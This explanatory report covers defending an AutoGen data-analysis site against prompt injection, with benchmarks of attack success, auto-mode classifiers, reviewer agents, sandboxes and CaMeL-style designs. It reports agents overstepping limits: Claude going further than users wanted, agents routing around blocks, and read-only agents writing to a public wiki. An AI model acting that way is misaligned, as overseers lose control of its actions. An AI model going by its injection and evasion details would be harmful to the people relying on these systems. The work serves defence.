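AutoGen is a Python framework, so the Python version matters more here. In pull request 22008, *Prompt injection detection for python*, BazookaMusic (2026) proposed replacing the experimental query with the same pair of queries used for JavaScript. A trial on public projects produced 86 alerts, and Opus, one of Anthropic's Claude models, checked each against the project's source code.

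| Query | Alerts | Real paths | Real path, but with an unrecognised check | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| User prompt | 83 | 82 | 0 | 1 |

The query is labeled low-precision even though 82 of its 83 alerts were correct. Opus counted an alert as correct if untrusted text reached the prompt, whether or not the text could do harm there, and nearly every chatbot meets that standard. An alert about a question-answering assistant for YouTube videos therefore counts the same as one about a program that operates a computer's screen.

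The 83 alerts are also less varied than they might seem, because 38 came from one collection of demonstration apps and 17 from a single research tool in which the same web request reached many prompts. The test doesn't show how many paths the queries missed.

The only false alarm arose because CodeQL treated a call to one class named GPT as a possible call to an unrelated class with the same name and similar methods. The unrecognised check was a rule that an identifier could contain only lower-case letters, digits and underscores, which leaves little room for an instruction. BazookaMusic called that alert a false positive, while Opus's report counted the path as real. Teams can handle such cases themselves, since InfoQ (2026) reports that CodeQL now lets them declare a function or a validation check as a sanitiser without writing a custom query. However, declaring a useless check as a sanitiser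 would silence a correct alert.

### Is initiate_chat covered?

Both pull requests list the software whose prompts the queries recognise, including the libraries of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, OpenAI's agent framework, LangChain and OpenRouter. Neither pull request lists AutoGen or AG2, or mentions `initiate_chat`. One of the Python alerts was in AutoGPT, which is a different project from AutoGen despite the similar name.

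A developer who passes a web request straight to `initiate_chat` should therefore expect no alert from either query. AutoGen may later call OpenAI's library, but it does so inside its own code, which a scan of the application usually doesn't cover. The Python queries may also be unavailable by default. The pull request was still open in July, and GitHub's (2026) notes of 3 September for CodeQL 2.26.4 list a change to Python taint tracking but no prompt injection query.

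A team could fill this gap by adding a sink to CodeQL. CodeQL keeps many of its sinks in simple model files, which identify each sink by function name and argument position. The message passed to `initiate_chat` should fit that format, because CodeQL wouldn't have to check a role to know that the message goes to an agent.

Psalm, a checking tool for PHP, relies on developers to identify which function arguments are model prompts. In the example in Psalm's *TaintedLlmPrompt*, a comment above a function marks one of its arguments as a prompt, and Psalm raises an alert if user-controlled input can reach that argument. This works with any framework, including a company's own, but only if a developer remembers to add the comment.

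### The other end of the path

Sonar, a company that makes code-checking tools, has a rule that flags agents that execute code without a sandbox. Its examples cover AutoGen, CrewAI, LangChain and smolagents, a small agent framework from Hugging Face. An alert means that a harmful program could reach the host computer. It doesn't show whether a stranger can influence what the agent writes, so an agent on a public website gets the same alert as one on a student's laptop.

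CodeQL's user-prompt query shows that a stranger can influence the model but doesn't track what happens to the model's reply, so it can flag a site that only displays the reply as text. JFrog, a software security company, distinguishes isolated prompt injection, where the model isn't connected to anything dangerous, from integrated prompt injection, where its output leads to an operation such as running a command.

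The alert an owner most needs would fire when a web request can reach the first message of a chat and an agent in that chat runs code outside a suitable sandbox. By Trent's definition, the model's reply should still count as tainted, since the visitor influences it even if none of the visitor's words appear in it. A rule for AutoGen would also have to treat a missing `code_execution_config` on a `UserProxyAgent` as permission to run code, because the agent can run code by default.

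Neither GitHub's queries nor Sonar's rule makes this connection, so a person has to. If both tools raise an alert about the same application, its owner should check whether the alerts concern the same chat.

### Three versions of one site

Suppose the data-analysis site began as a script on its developer's laptop. The developer then put it online by replacing the fixed question with whatever a visitor types, but didn't change the agents' settings. Later, the developer rebuilt it with a separate container for each visitor. A reviewer can ask the same six questions about each version.

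| Question | Laptop script | First public site | Rebuilt site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the text? | The developer | Any visitor | Any visitor |
| Which agent receives it? | Code writer | Code writer | Code writer |
| Does code run? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who approves it? | The developer | The visitor | Nobody |
| Where does it run? | Directly on the laptop | Directly on the server | In a new container with no network access |
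| Which secrets are within reach? | The developer's own files and keys | The model key, the database password and other visitors' spreadsheets | None of the owner's, only that visitor's spreadsheet |
| **Verdict** | Acceptable for the developer's own questions | Do not release | Ready for testing |

Sonar's rule would flag the laptop script, but the user-prompt query would not, because the script doesn't handle a web request. The developer can reasonably accept the risk while experimenting, as long as they don't open other people's files.

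The first public site would set off both alerts if the owner had added `initiate_chat` to the query. A reviewer who looked only at the agents would see the same settings as on the laptop, including `human_input_mode` set to ALWAYS. But over the websocket, visitors approve their own programs.

On the rebuilt site, only the user-prompt query would raise an alert. Visitors can still choose what runs, and nobody approves it, so those two answers are no better than before. The last two answers are better because a harmful program could spoil that visitor's own analysis and use some computing time, but would have to escape from the container to do much else.

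All three versions send the text to the code writer. If a version sent it straight to the executor, the verdict on that version couldn't rely on the model at all.

### What a scan misses

A static analysis tool can follow only the code that exists when it runs. If a visitor supplies a link, the code-writing agent writes a program during the chat to download the page. That download isn't in the site's source code, so the tool can't use it as a starting point for tracing untrusted input.

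Stored text is hard to trace for a similar reason. In the Python trial, CodeQL traced interview transcripts into a database and back out into a prompt. But an assistant may save a note through a general-purpose tool and retrieve it weeks later by searching for similar text, in which case the source code has no clear link between the saving and the retrieval.

The same problem arises when an orchestrator chooses the next agent. The program may contain only a list of agents and an instruction to call whichever one the model names, with no direct call from the reading agent to the executor. An analysis tool can treat every agent as able to call every other, which produces many false alarms, or it can miss the path. For any team that includes an executor, a reviewer should probably assume that every agent can call every other.

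Some important settings aren't in the code. The environment variable that turns Docker off for every AutoGen agent may be set only on the server. Static analysis can also lose track of user input in ordinary Python. Until the September release, CodeQL followed text that a program added to a list with `append` but not with `extend` or `insert`, and a chat history is typically a list of messages.

GitHub has begun using language models to look for problems that fixed rules miss. Its AI Scan can now examine a whole repository, according to *AI Scan for repositories in public preview* (2026). GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests* describes a separate feature, AI applications scanning, which looks for risks such as indirect prompt injection in agents. Enabling AI Scan for pull requests doesn't turn this feature on, so an owner has to enable it separately. GitHub warns that AI Scan's findings on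 pull requests may include false positives, and the findings can't yet block a change from going into the product.

### Testing with a harmless marker

The owner can also test the running application, preferably on a copy without real customer data. The tester asks the agent for a program that prints a random word, then looks for the word in the executor's log, because the model could write the word in its reply without running any code. If the executor printed the word, user input can lead to code execution, even if every scan was clean.

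The tester should repeat this for each input route, including an uploaded file, a linked page that the tester controls and a preference saved in an earlier chat. A scan is most likely to miss these routes.

One failed attempt doesn't show that a route is closed, because a model can respond differently each time. If it complies with 5% of attempts, ten independent attempts will all fail about 60% of the time. It takes around 60 failures in a row to be fairly confident that the rate is below 5%, and that conclusion applies only to the wording tested. The result can change when the owner switches to another model.

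Testing the sandbox is easier because the tester can give the executor a fixed program without involving the model. The program might try to open a dummy password file outside its working folder and connect to the owner's test server. Both attempts should fail. The owner can run this check automatically before every release, and it would catch a changed Docker setting on the server.

On a weather chatbot with code execution turned off, the random word should never appear in an executor's log, and a single appearance is a reason to stop the release. The data-analysis site is meant to run programs for visitors, so the word will probably appear there at the first attempt, and the release decision depends instead on the dummy file and the test server.

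## How well do trained models, filters and reviewing agents stop injections?

The owner of the data-analysis site can have a language model judge visitors' questions, which a fixed list can't clean. The model that writes the code can learn to rank instructions by their source, and the application can mark text whose instructions the model shouldn't follow. A classifier, a model that sorts input into categories such as "allow" and "block", can screen incoming text or proposed actions. A second agent can review the code before the executor runs it.

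Trained models, filters and reviewing agents can all miss attacks or interfere with honest requests. A defence that blocks every request has an attack success rate of zero, so that rate means little without the number of honest requests the defence blocked.

### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers teach a model this ranking by collecting conversations in which two sources conflict and rewarding replies that follow the higher-ranking one. The system prompt might limit the assistant to spreadsheets while the user asks for a poem, or a web page might contain an order that nobody in the conversation gave. The system prompt usually ranks first and the user second. Documents and tool results should supply information but have no authority. Training only gives the model a tendency to follow the ranking, and the models that Laddha and colleagues tested had learned it very unevenly.

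The best models, however, have become very resistant to instructions planted in documents and tool results. Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions in which people attack AI agents, and builds a benchmark from attacks that work on many models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results on this benchmark for 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Five of the model's 7,124 runs ended in a successful attack. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time.

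With 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without any safeguards specific to prompt injection. However, a separate classifier for cybersecurity risks passed about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs to an older model, Opus 4.8, which resisted the attacks equally well.

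All of those attacks were indirect. A visitor who types a harmful request has the authority of a user, so the ranking helps only if the system prompt forbids the request. Otherwise the site depends on the model to refuse. The closest published test gave Claude Code 61 malicious requests, such as requests for help with malware, and 61 permitted ones, ten times each. According to Anthropic, the model behind Fable 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and carried out 98.4% of the permitted ones. So a model that ignores nearly all planted instructions may still fail to refuse about one in ten malicious requests from its user.

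Opus 5 refused fewer malicious requests (83.6%) but carried out 99.7% of the permitted ones. Anthropic reported a similar tradeoff when Sonnet 5 came out in June, saying that the model refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more requests it should have accepted.

Resistance to injection and refusal of harmful requests don't necessarily improve together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test but refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. An owner who chose it for its injection scores alone could get a model that is more helpful to a hostile visitor.

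### Marking untrusted text

An application can put markers around a document or change how its text looks, for example by replacing every space with an unusual symbol. The system prompt then tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way. Microsoft calls this spotlighting and combines it with a classifier named Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

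On the data-analysis site, the application can identify and mark all the text that came from the spreadsheet. It can't mark the visitor's question, because the code writer has to follow it, so this defence doesn't stop a pineapple request typed in the text box.

Pasted text is harder to handle because it arrives in the same box as the question. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists obeying instructions inside pasted text as a problem developers may notice, and recommends marking that text. To do that, the application must first detect the paste. Panthi and colleagues also found that markers reduce mix-ups but don't eliminate them.

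Marking text as untrusted doesn't block any requests, but it can make the assistant less useful. A visitor might paste a list of questions from their manager and want answers to all of them. If the application marks the list, the model may summarise the questions instead of answering them. The application's owner probably won't find out, because no error appears.

### Screening text and actions in auto mode

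A classifier can check text before the assistant's model acts on it, or check an action before it happens. Claude Code's auto mode does both, and replaces most of the prompts that ask a developer to approve a command. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would use auto mode by default from 14 August.

The first check is a probe that scans web pages, file contents and command output. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the probe leaves suspicious text in place and adds a warning that tells the agent to distrust it and return to what the user wanted.

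The second check covers the agent's actions. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, but its shell commands and web requests go to a classifier. The first stage gives a one-word verdict and defaults to blocking in unclear cases. If the verdict is to block, a second stage reviews the action with written reasoning.

Adding the second stage means that far fewer harmless actions are blocked, but more harmful ones get through. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, while the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out, the share that got through rose from 1.8% with the first stage alone to 5.7% with both.

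Anthropic also tested the full system on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, and the system missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

After a wrong block, the agent usually needs only one more attempt, because it receives the reason for the block and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts a person, or stops if nobody is there. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block. That figure includes justified blocks, so it isn't a rate of false alarms.

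The action classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also leaves out tool results, because they can contain injections. This design suits a developer at their own computer, where the user's messages are the best evidence of what the user wants.

On the data-analysis site, the same design would treat a hostile visitor's message as consent. The visitor asked for a pineapple program and the agent proposes to run one, so the action matches the request. Some rules would still help, since auto mode should never approve sending secrets to an outside address, whoever asks. But if the executor prints the data in the chat, the visitor can steal it without an outside address. The site's owner would have to rewrite the classifier's instructions to make it compare each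 program with the site's purpose.

The laundering problem that Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated also arises in teams of agents. A classifier watching only a sub-agent would treat the orchestrator's instructions as the user's, and so treat every task as authorised. Anthropic therefore checks each task when the orchestrator hands it over, and can block it. It checks again when the results come back, but then only adds a warning. Anthropic doesn't report separately how often each check works.

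### What the tests of auto mode measured

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test auto mode on 72 indirect injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen. A successful attack would, for example, have leaked sensitive data or committed financial fraud. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times. According to Anthropic, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Of 720 attempts, 42 (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, using a comparable mode named Auto-review.

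Trajectory Labs' test shows much more about the Claude models' own resistance to injections than about auto mode. When the same models ran without auto mode, the attacks' average success rate was only 0.09%, or two successes in 2,160 attempts, and the fall to zero with auto mode could easily be chance. In Codex, however, the rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with Auto-review, so the extra check clearly mattered there.

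The attacks were also somewhat out of date, because Trajectory Labs had optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7 and nobody adapted them to the models in the test. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results, so the Codex figure may be out of date too. An outside result from August 2026 was far less favourable, with attacks succeeding 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample.

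Two other tests are more informative about the classifier, because they gave it dangerous actions directly. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one approval prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 89% of these commands, while the testers rejected 13.6%.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode at first missed 12% of them. The miss rate fell to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Anthropic had never had access to some of the attacks in the second round, which makes the improvement more convincing.

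A classifier that misses 7% to 11% of dangerous actions is useful, but it couldn't have kept all 720 attempts from succeeding if the model had often proposed such actions. An owner who puts the same classifier around a weaker model is unlikely to get the same result.

### How much does zero out of 720 prove?

Suppose the 720 attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, p. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)⁷²⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.4%. A higher success rate would make 720 failures even less likely, so statisticians call 0.4% the 95% upper bound. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

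The attempts probably weren't independent, though. The ten runs of each scenario used the same task and model, and an attack that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. In the extreme case, ten runs are no more informative than one, so the sample is 72 scenarios and the upper bound is about 4%. The data-analysis site is a new scenario rather than another run of an old one, so 4% is the more sensible figure for its owner to plan with.

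Neither bound covers a new kind of attack. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the attack success rate against Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark as 2.0% after 15 attempts. By September, Anthropic was reporting 4.8%, probably because the newer results included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

### When the attacker can keep trying

PYMNTS describes a 1% success rate against Anthropic's browser extension as a meaningful risk. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). At 0.4%, the upper bound from the 720 attempts, that chance is still about a third.

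An attacker using the data-analysis site gets a reply within seconds and can reword the injection and try again, so 100 attempts could take an afternoon. Someone who plants an instruction in a web page may have to wait days for an assistant to read it, and may never find out what happened.

Real attempts aren't fully independent, because some targets are much harder than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates for that older model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If attempts were independent, the rates would have been 38% after ten and 99% after 100. VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6 differ even more between settings. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the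 rate reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

An attacker who learns from failures is more dangerous than one who repeats a fixed list of attacks. Anthropic warns that tests with fixed attacks can give "a false sense of security", and also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer ones. The table shows the results for models that reasoned before answering, with and without the probes that scan incoming text.

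| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

On the coding part of the fixed benchmark, injections succeeded against Fable 5.1 in only 0.3% of cases within 15 attempts. Against Shade, the model failed in 9.26% of single attempts. It also did much worse than Sonnet 5, so an owner can't assume that the most capable model is the most resistant.

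The probes helped Fable 5.1 a lot, but the attack success rate, which averaged 2.05% per attempt, varied widely between scenarios. After 200 attempts at each of the 40 scenarios, 18 had been broken and 22 had held. If every attempt had had a 2.05% chance of success, about 39 would have been broken. An owner can't tell in advance whether a new application will resemble the scenarios that held or the ones that broke.

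Anthropic says this test deliberately favours the attacker, because real attackers don't usually know the target in advance and repeated attempts make detection more likely. The first reason is weaker for a public website, where anyone can open an account and practise, and the second applies only if someone monitors the attempts. Limiting the number of messages and suspending accounts after several blocked programs would make the per-attempt rate more relevant, although a determined attacker can open more accounts.

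### A second agent that reviews the code

The site's owner could add an agent that reads each program before the executor runs it. This is easier than filtering the text box, because the agent can look at what the program does rather than guess what a question might lead to.

Bowers, Khapre and Kalita (2025), in *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development*, tested the idea with teams of agents built in AutoGen. The teams solved 164 short programming problems, and the researchers ran every test three times. The attacker added a harmful function to the code after the code writer had finished, either once or after every new version. Because the attacker didn't type anything into a chat, the results show how well agents notice bad code but not how well they resist a visitor's message.

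| Team, using GPT-4.1-mini | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Code writer alone | 100% |
| Code writer and tester | 92.48% to 100% |
| Code writer, reviewer and tester | 1.42% to 6.71% |
| Code writer, tester and security agent | 0% |
| The same team with a security agent, after the attacker adapted | 71.95% |

The tester helped little because the harmful function didn't stop the program from giving correct answers. With weaker models, a single injection survived only about a quarter of the time, because their programs often failed the tests and the rewritten version no longer contained the harmful function. GPT-4.1-mini usually solved the problem at the first attempt, so the harmful function stayed in.

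The reviewer did much better, even though its instructions didn't mention security and only told it to check whether the code was correct. The result depended on the model, though. With two small open models, Code Llama and Mistral, the harmful function survived about 95% of the time when the attacker could add it repeatedly.

Bowers and colleagues found that adapting the attack raised its success rate against a dedicated security agent from 0% to 71.95%. The security agent is also a language model and has to read material that the attacker controls, so its perfect score against the first attack was weak evidence that it would stop the next one.

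GPT-4.1-mini wrongly rejected about 0.8% of clean programs, while Code Llama wrongly rejected about 27%. Reviewing also takes time and money. Without an attack, adding the reviewer increased the number of calls to GPT-4.1-mini from about 347 to 529 for the 164 problems. Under repeated attack, the number of calls reached 1,153 because rejected code went back for another round. The security agent added only one call per problem.

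The models were small and the programs were short, so these rates won't hold for a current model reviewing a large project. A stronger reviewer should notice more, but harmful code is also easier to hide in a real project. On the data-analysis site, the reviewer would need to know what the site is for, because a program that prints "pineapple" is safe, and an agent that looks only for security problems should approve it.

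### Is a low rate good enough?

Cat Wu of Anthropic said in July that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Attacks on Opus 5's browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's article on the model.

The case for layers is that an attack has to get past several different checks. The probe must miss the planted instruction, the model must follow it, and then a classifier that never receives the planted text must allow the resulting action. If three layers each missed 10% of attacks independently, one attack in 1,000 would get through. Attackers would need more skill and more attempts, which cost money and leave traces in the logs, and many would presumably choose an easier target.

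Critics reply that a low attack success rate doesn't guarantee security. A parameterised query stops SQL injection however the attacker words it, but if 0.1% of attacks get past a model or classifier, a patient attacker can still find one that works. Others share David C's doubts about a complete fix. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

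The argument for layers is also optimistic in multiplying their failure rates, because the layers are usually language models themselves, and a request that gets past one by seeming reasonable may well get past the next. When the attacker is the user, layers that scan documents have nothing to find, and a layer that relies on the user's wishes works in the attacker's favor.

The critics are right that these defences can't guarantee protection, and Anthropic doesn't really dispute it. It writes that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. But cutting the attack success rate from 50% to 1% is worthwhile wherever an occasional success would do little damage. The owner of the data-analysis site could accept a rate of 2% if a harmful program could reach only the visitor's own spreadsheet, but even 0.1% would be too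 high if it could reach the database password, because a single success would expose every customer.

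## Which designs limit the harm when an injection succeeds?

The owner of the data-analysis site can't reduce the attack success rate to zero, but can limit what a successful attack can reach. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post on securing agents, gives the rule of thumb that an injection, or a mistake by the model, can make an agent do anything a user could ask it to do. So the owner should plan as if some visitor will eventually get the agent to run any program they choose.

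### Does the assistant need to run code?

The strongest measure is to have no code executor at all, which suits a site like the weather chatbot.

Many requests to the data-analysis site are probably routine, such as totals by month or a line chart. The owner could write a function for each. The model would then turn "plot my sales by month" into the name of a function and two column names, and the application would check that all three exist before calling the function. A visitor who asked for a program that prints "pineapple" might get a chart with that title, but would not get a program.

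*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes the action-selector pattern, in which the model can only choose from a fixed list of actions. The model never receives the results of those actions, so text in a spreadsheet can't influence it. The drawback is that the developer has to think of every action in advance, and visitors lose the free-form analysis that may have brought them to the site.

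Letting the model write SQL queries is a compromise. SQL can do much less than Python, and a database can limit what each account may read or change. The account that runs the queries should be able to read the current visitor's data and do nothing else.

The owner could also offer fixed functions for common requests and Python for the rest. This adds little security, because an attacker will ask for something the functions don't cover. Limiting Python to customers the owner knows would help.

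### Where should the program run?

AG2 Classic can run code in a local process, in a Docker container or on an outside service. Microsoft's execute_code tool runs it in a small virtual machine. The table compares what a harmful program can reach from each.

| Where it runs | Files | Network | Credentials | What separates it from the site's server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local process | Everything the site's account can read | Everything the server can contact | The site's environment variables and key files | Only the account's permissions |
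| Container | Its own files and any shared folder | Often open unless the owner closes it | Any that the owner passes in, and sometimes the cloud server's access token | The kernel, which it shares with the server |
| Small virtual machine | Its own files and any shared folder | Whatever the owner connects | Any that the owner passes in | Its own kernel and the software that runs virtual machines |
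| Remote sandbox | Whatever the site uploads | Depends on the provider's settings | Any that the site sends | It is on a different computer, often shared with the provider's other customers |

A small virtual machine is harder to escape than a container, because a flaw in its own kernel doesn't give a program control of the server. But a program in either one can read any passwords in a folder the owner shares with it. AG2's Docker executor gives the container access to a working folder on the server, and AG2's example also passes in a token as an environment variable, which any program in the container can read. Unit 42 took credentials from a shared folder without escaping the sandbox, so the owner should check which folders and tokens are shared before switching to a stronger sandbox.

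A remote sandbox protects the server best, but it sends visitors' spreadsheets to another company and relies on that company to keep its customers apart. Wherever the program runs, the owner should give each visitor a fresh environment, delete it afterwards, and limit its memory and running time. AG2's examples stop a program after ten seconds, but a visitor can start many programs, so the site also needs to limit how many each visitor can run.

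If the sandbox is missing, perhaps because Docker has crashed or somebody has moved the site to a new server, the application must refuse to run code. Visitors will complain about the error and the owner will fix it. If the application runs the code on the host instead, it keeps producing charts and nobody notices that every program can now read the database password. An attacker may even be able to cause the failure, for example by using up the server's memory. CrewAI's old tool had this problem because it silently switched to weaker protection.

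### Taking away secrets and the network

Keeping passwords and keys out of the container stops a malicious program from reading them there. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe systems that keep credentials with an intermediary, which makes requests on the agent's behalf. On the data-analysis site, the application can be this intermediary. It calls the language model, fetches the visitor's spreadsheet from the database and copies the file into the container, so the program needs neither the model key nor the database password.

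If some analyses need share prices, a small service outside the container can hold the key to the price data and accept only a company name and a date. A harmful program in the container can then only request prices, so it can do little more than waste requests. If the key were in the container, the program could steal it, and the thief could use it anywhere until the owner replaced it.

The container should also have no outbound network access. Programs then can't install packages while they run, so the owner has to include the usual ones in advance. The program in AG2's share-price example did install packages while it ran, so it would need this change.

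A list of permitted addresses is a weaker substitute. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Flowsh* that fetching a public page is normally harmless, but not if the address contains confidential data. The server receives the address even when the program is only reading a page. They cite a case in which OpenAI agents that were only allowed to read the web wrote to a public wiki.

A useful rule is that no single agent should have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders, a combination security specialists call the "lethal trifecta". Microsoft gives the example of a coding assistant with access to a company's private code that reads a public bug report containing an injection, then posts some of the private code in a public comment. This leak requires all three elements, so it couldn't have happened if the assistant had worked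 only on public code or been unable to post publicly. An agent that follows the rule may still do other harm, such as deleting files.

When an honest visitor uploads a supplier's spreadsheet, the site has both private data and untrusted content, so it has to prevent communication with outsiders, including through the agent's reply. If the site displays images from any address, the visitor's browser can send data to an attacker by loading one, so the site should load images only from its own server. When the visitor is the attacker, the owner can't block the agent's reply and has to keep other people's data out of the container instead.

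### How much usefulness do restrictions cost?

Kim and colleagues tested restrictions and assumed that the model would offer no resistance. Once the model had read a planted text, the simulated attacker controlled everything it wrote. The tests used 17 office tasks, such as managing email and finding related research, with 19 attacks hidden in emails, web pages and bug reports, and 89 attack-free tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The model was GPT-6.2 Sol, and every task ran three times with nobody available to approve anything.

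| Protection | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Terminal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 51 of 51 | 94.1% | 77.9% |
| Standard sandbox | 3 of 39 | 76.5% | 64.8% |
| Strict sandbox | 0 of 39 | 47.1% | 2.2% |
| Flowsh | 0 of 40 | 58.8% | 61.8% |

The lax sandbox allowed everything. The standard one, based on Claude Code's settings, protected important configuration files and allowed connections to common sites. It failed three times, each time to the same attack, which changed a code editor's settings file. The strict sandbox allowed connections only to package repositories and made all files read-only, which probably explains why it completed almost no terminal tasks. The data-analysis site can avoid that particular problem by letting programs write to a disposable copy.

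Flowsh uses information-flow control. It labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. While a command runs, Flowsh tracks which files it opens and which servers it contacts, and gives the command the most restrictive combination of their labels. It holds the command's file changes in a temporary layer until it has checked them. It checks network requests before they leave, because they can't be undone once sent. A command that has read both an untrusted web page and a private file can't contact a server that isn't allowed to receive the file's contents. The labels stay with saved files, so a program that opens one later inherits them.

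The drop in completed tasks came almost entirely from those that mixed private and untrusted data. Without approval, Flowsh completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data and all six that used untrusted but public data. It completed only six of the 27 that needed both untrusted and private data. These results give an owner a fair estimate of how much task completion suffers under the trifecta rule when nobody can make an exception.

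### When does human approval help?

Allowing exceptions helped a good deal. With a simulated approver who was always right, Flowsh completed 88.2% of the office tasks and needed 1.2 approvals per completed task. The lax sandbox needed 6.7, because every action it couldn't guarantee was safe required approval. For terminal tasks, Flowsh needed 0.4 approvals per completed task and the lax sandbox needed 9.7. In 39 of 45 attacks, Flowsh's first approval request was for the attack itself.

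Human approvers make mistakes. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic as reporting that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the testers in Anthropic's study also approved most of the clearly dangerous commands, so many had evidently stopped reading or couldn't recognize the danger. Kim and colleagues say they haven't tested whether the extra information Flowsh can show would improve people's decisions.

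Approval works best when requests are rare and the person can understand what will happen. Someone sending an email through an assistant can check the recipient and the text on a screen. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that this is much harder through a voice interface, and that even a careful reader can miss data hidden in invisible characters. Most users can't judge shell commands at all. Approving a fixed list of commands in advance doesn't solve this, because a command that is harmless with one set of arguments may run other programs or overwrite files with another.

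On the data-analysis site, the owner's staff would have to approve the programs. Spending 30 seconds on each of 1,000 programs a day would take them more than eight hours. They could reasonably approve rare changes, such as connecting the site to a new data source, but not every chart.

### Keeping outside text away from decisions

A sandbox doesn't stop an agent from misusing a tool it is supposed to have, such as email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore start from the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. Suppose a visitor uploads a file of customer comments and asks the assistant to email a summary of the complaints to a manager, but one comment contains an instruction to send a copy to a stranger.

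Under the plan-then-execute pattern, the model lists its steps before it reads any comments: open the file, summarise the complaints, email the manager. Software carries out only those steps. An instruction injected through a comment can't add a second email, although it could still change what the summary says.

To find the complaints in a set of comments, the map-reduce pattern gives each comment to a separate copy of the model, which may only answer yes or no to whether that comment is a complaint. Ordinary software then collects the answers. A malicious comment can cause the model to misclassify it, but it can't affect how the others are classified.

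The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses a privileged model that has tools and a quarantined model that has none. When the task is to send a manager a summary of comments, the quarantined model reads the comments and writes the summary, and software stores it under a name. The privileged model uses that name to have the summary sent to the manager without reading it.

In the code-then-execute pattern, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a program. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses this pattern. Its planning model receives only the user's request and trusted information such as tool descriptions, and writes a Python program from them. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. Before the program sends the email, the interpreter can check the text and the address against the developer's rules, and refuse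 to send private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it. The comments can still determine which of the program's existing branches runs, for example depending on whether there are any complaints to send, but they can't add new branches.

AutoGen's two-agent chat works quite differently, because the code writer reads the output of one program before it writes the next.

### What CaMeL gains and loses

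When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested attacks on teams of agents, an average of 12.9% succeeded across five models without CaMeL, and 0.2% succeeded with CaMeL in every agent. In all the remaining successes, one agent had passed untrusted text to another as an instruction. The researchers fixed this with multi-CaMeL, which separates each message into instructions and values from tools. The instructions can't contain anything derived from a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model can use the values by name but can't read them. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL.

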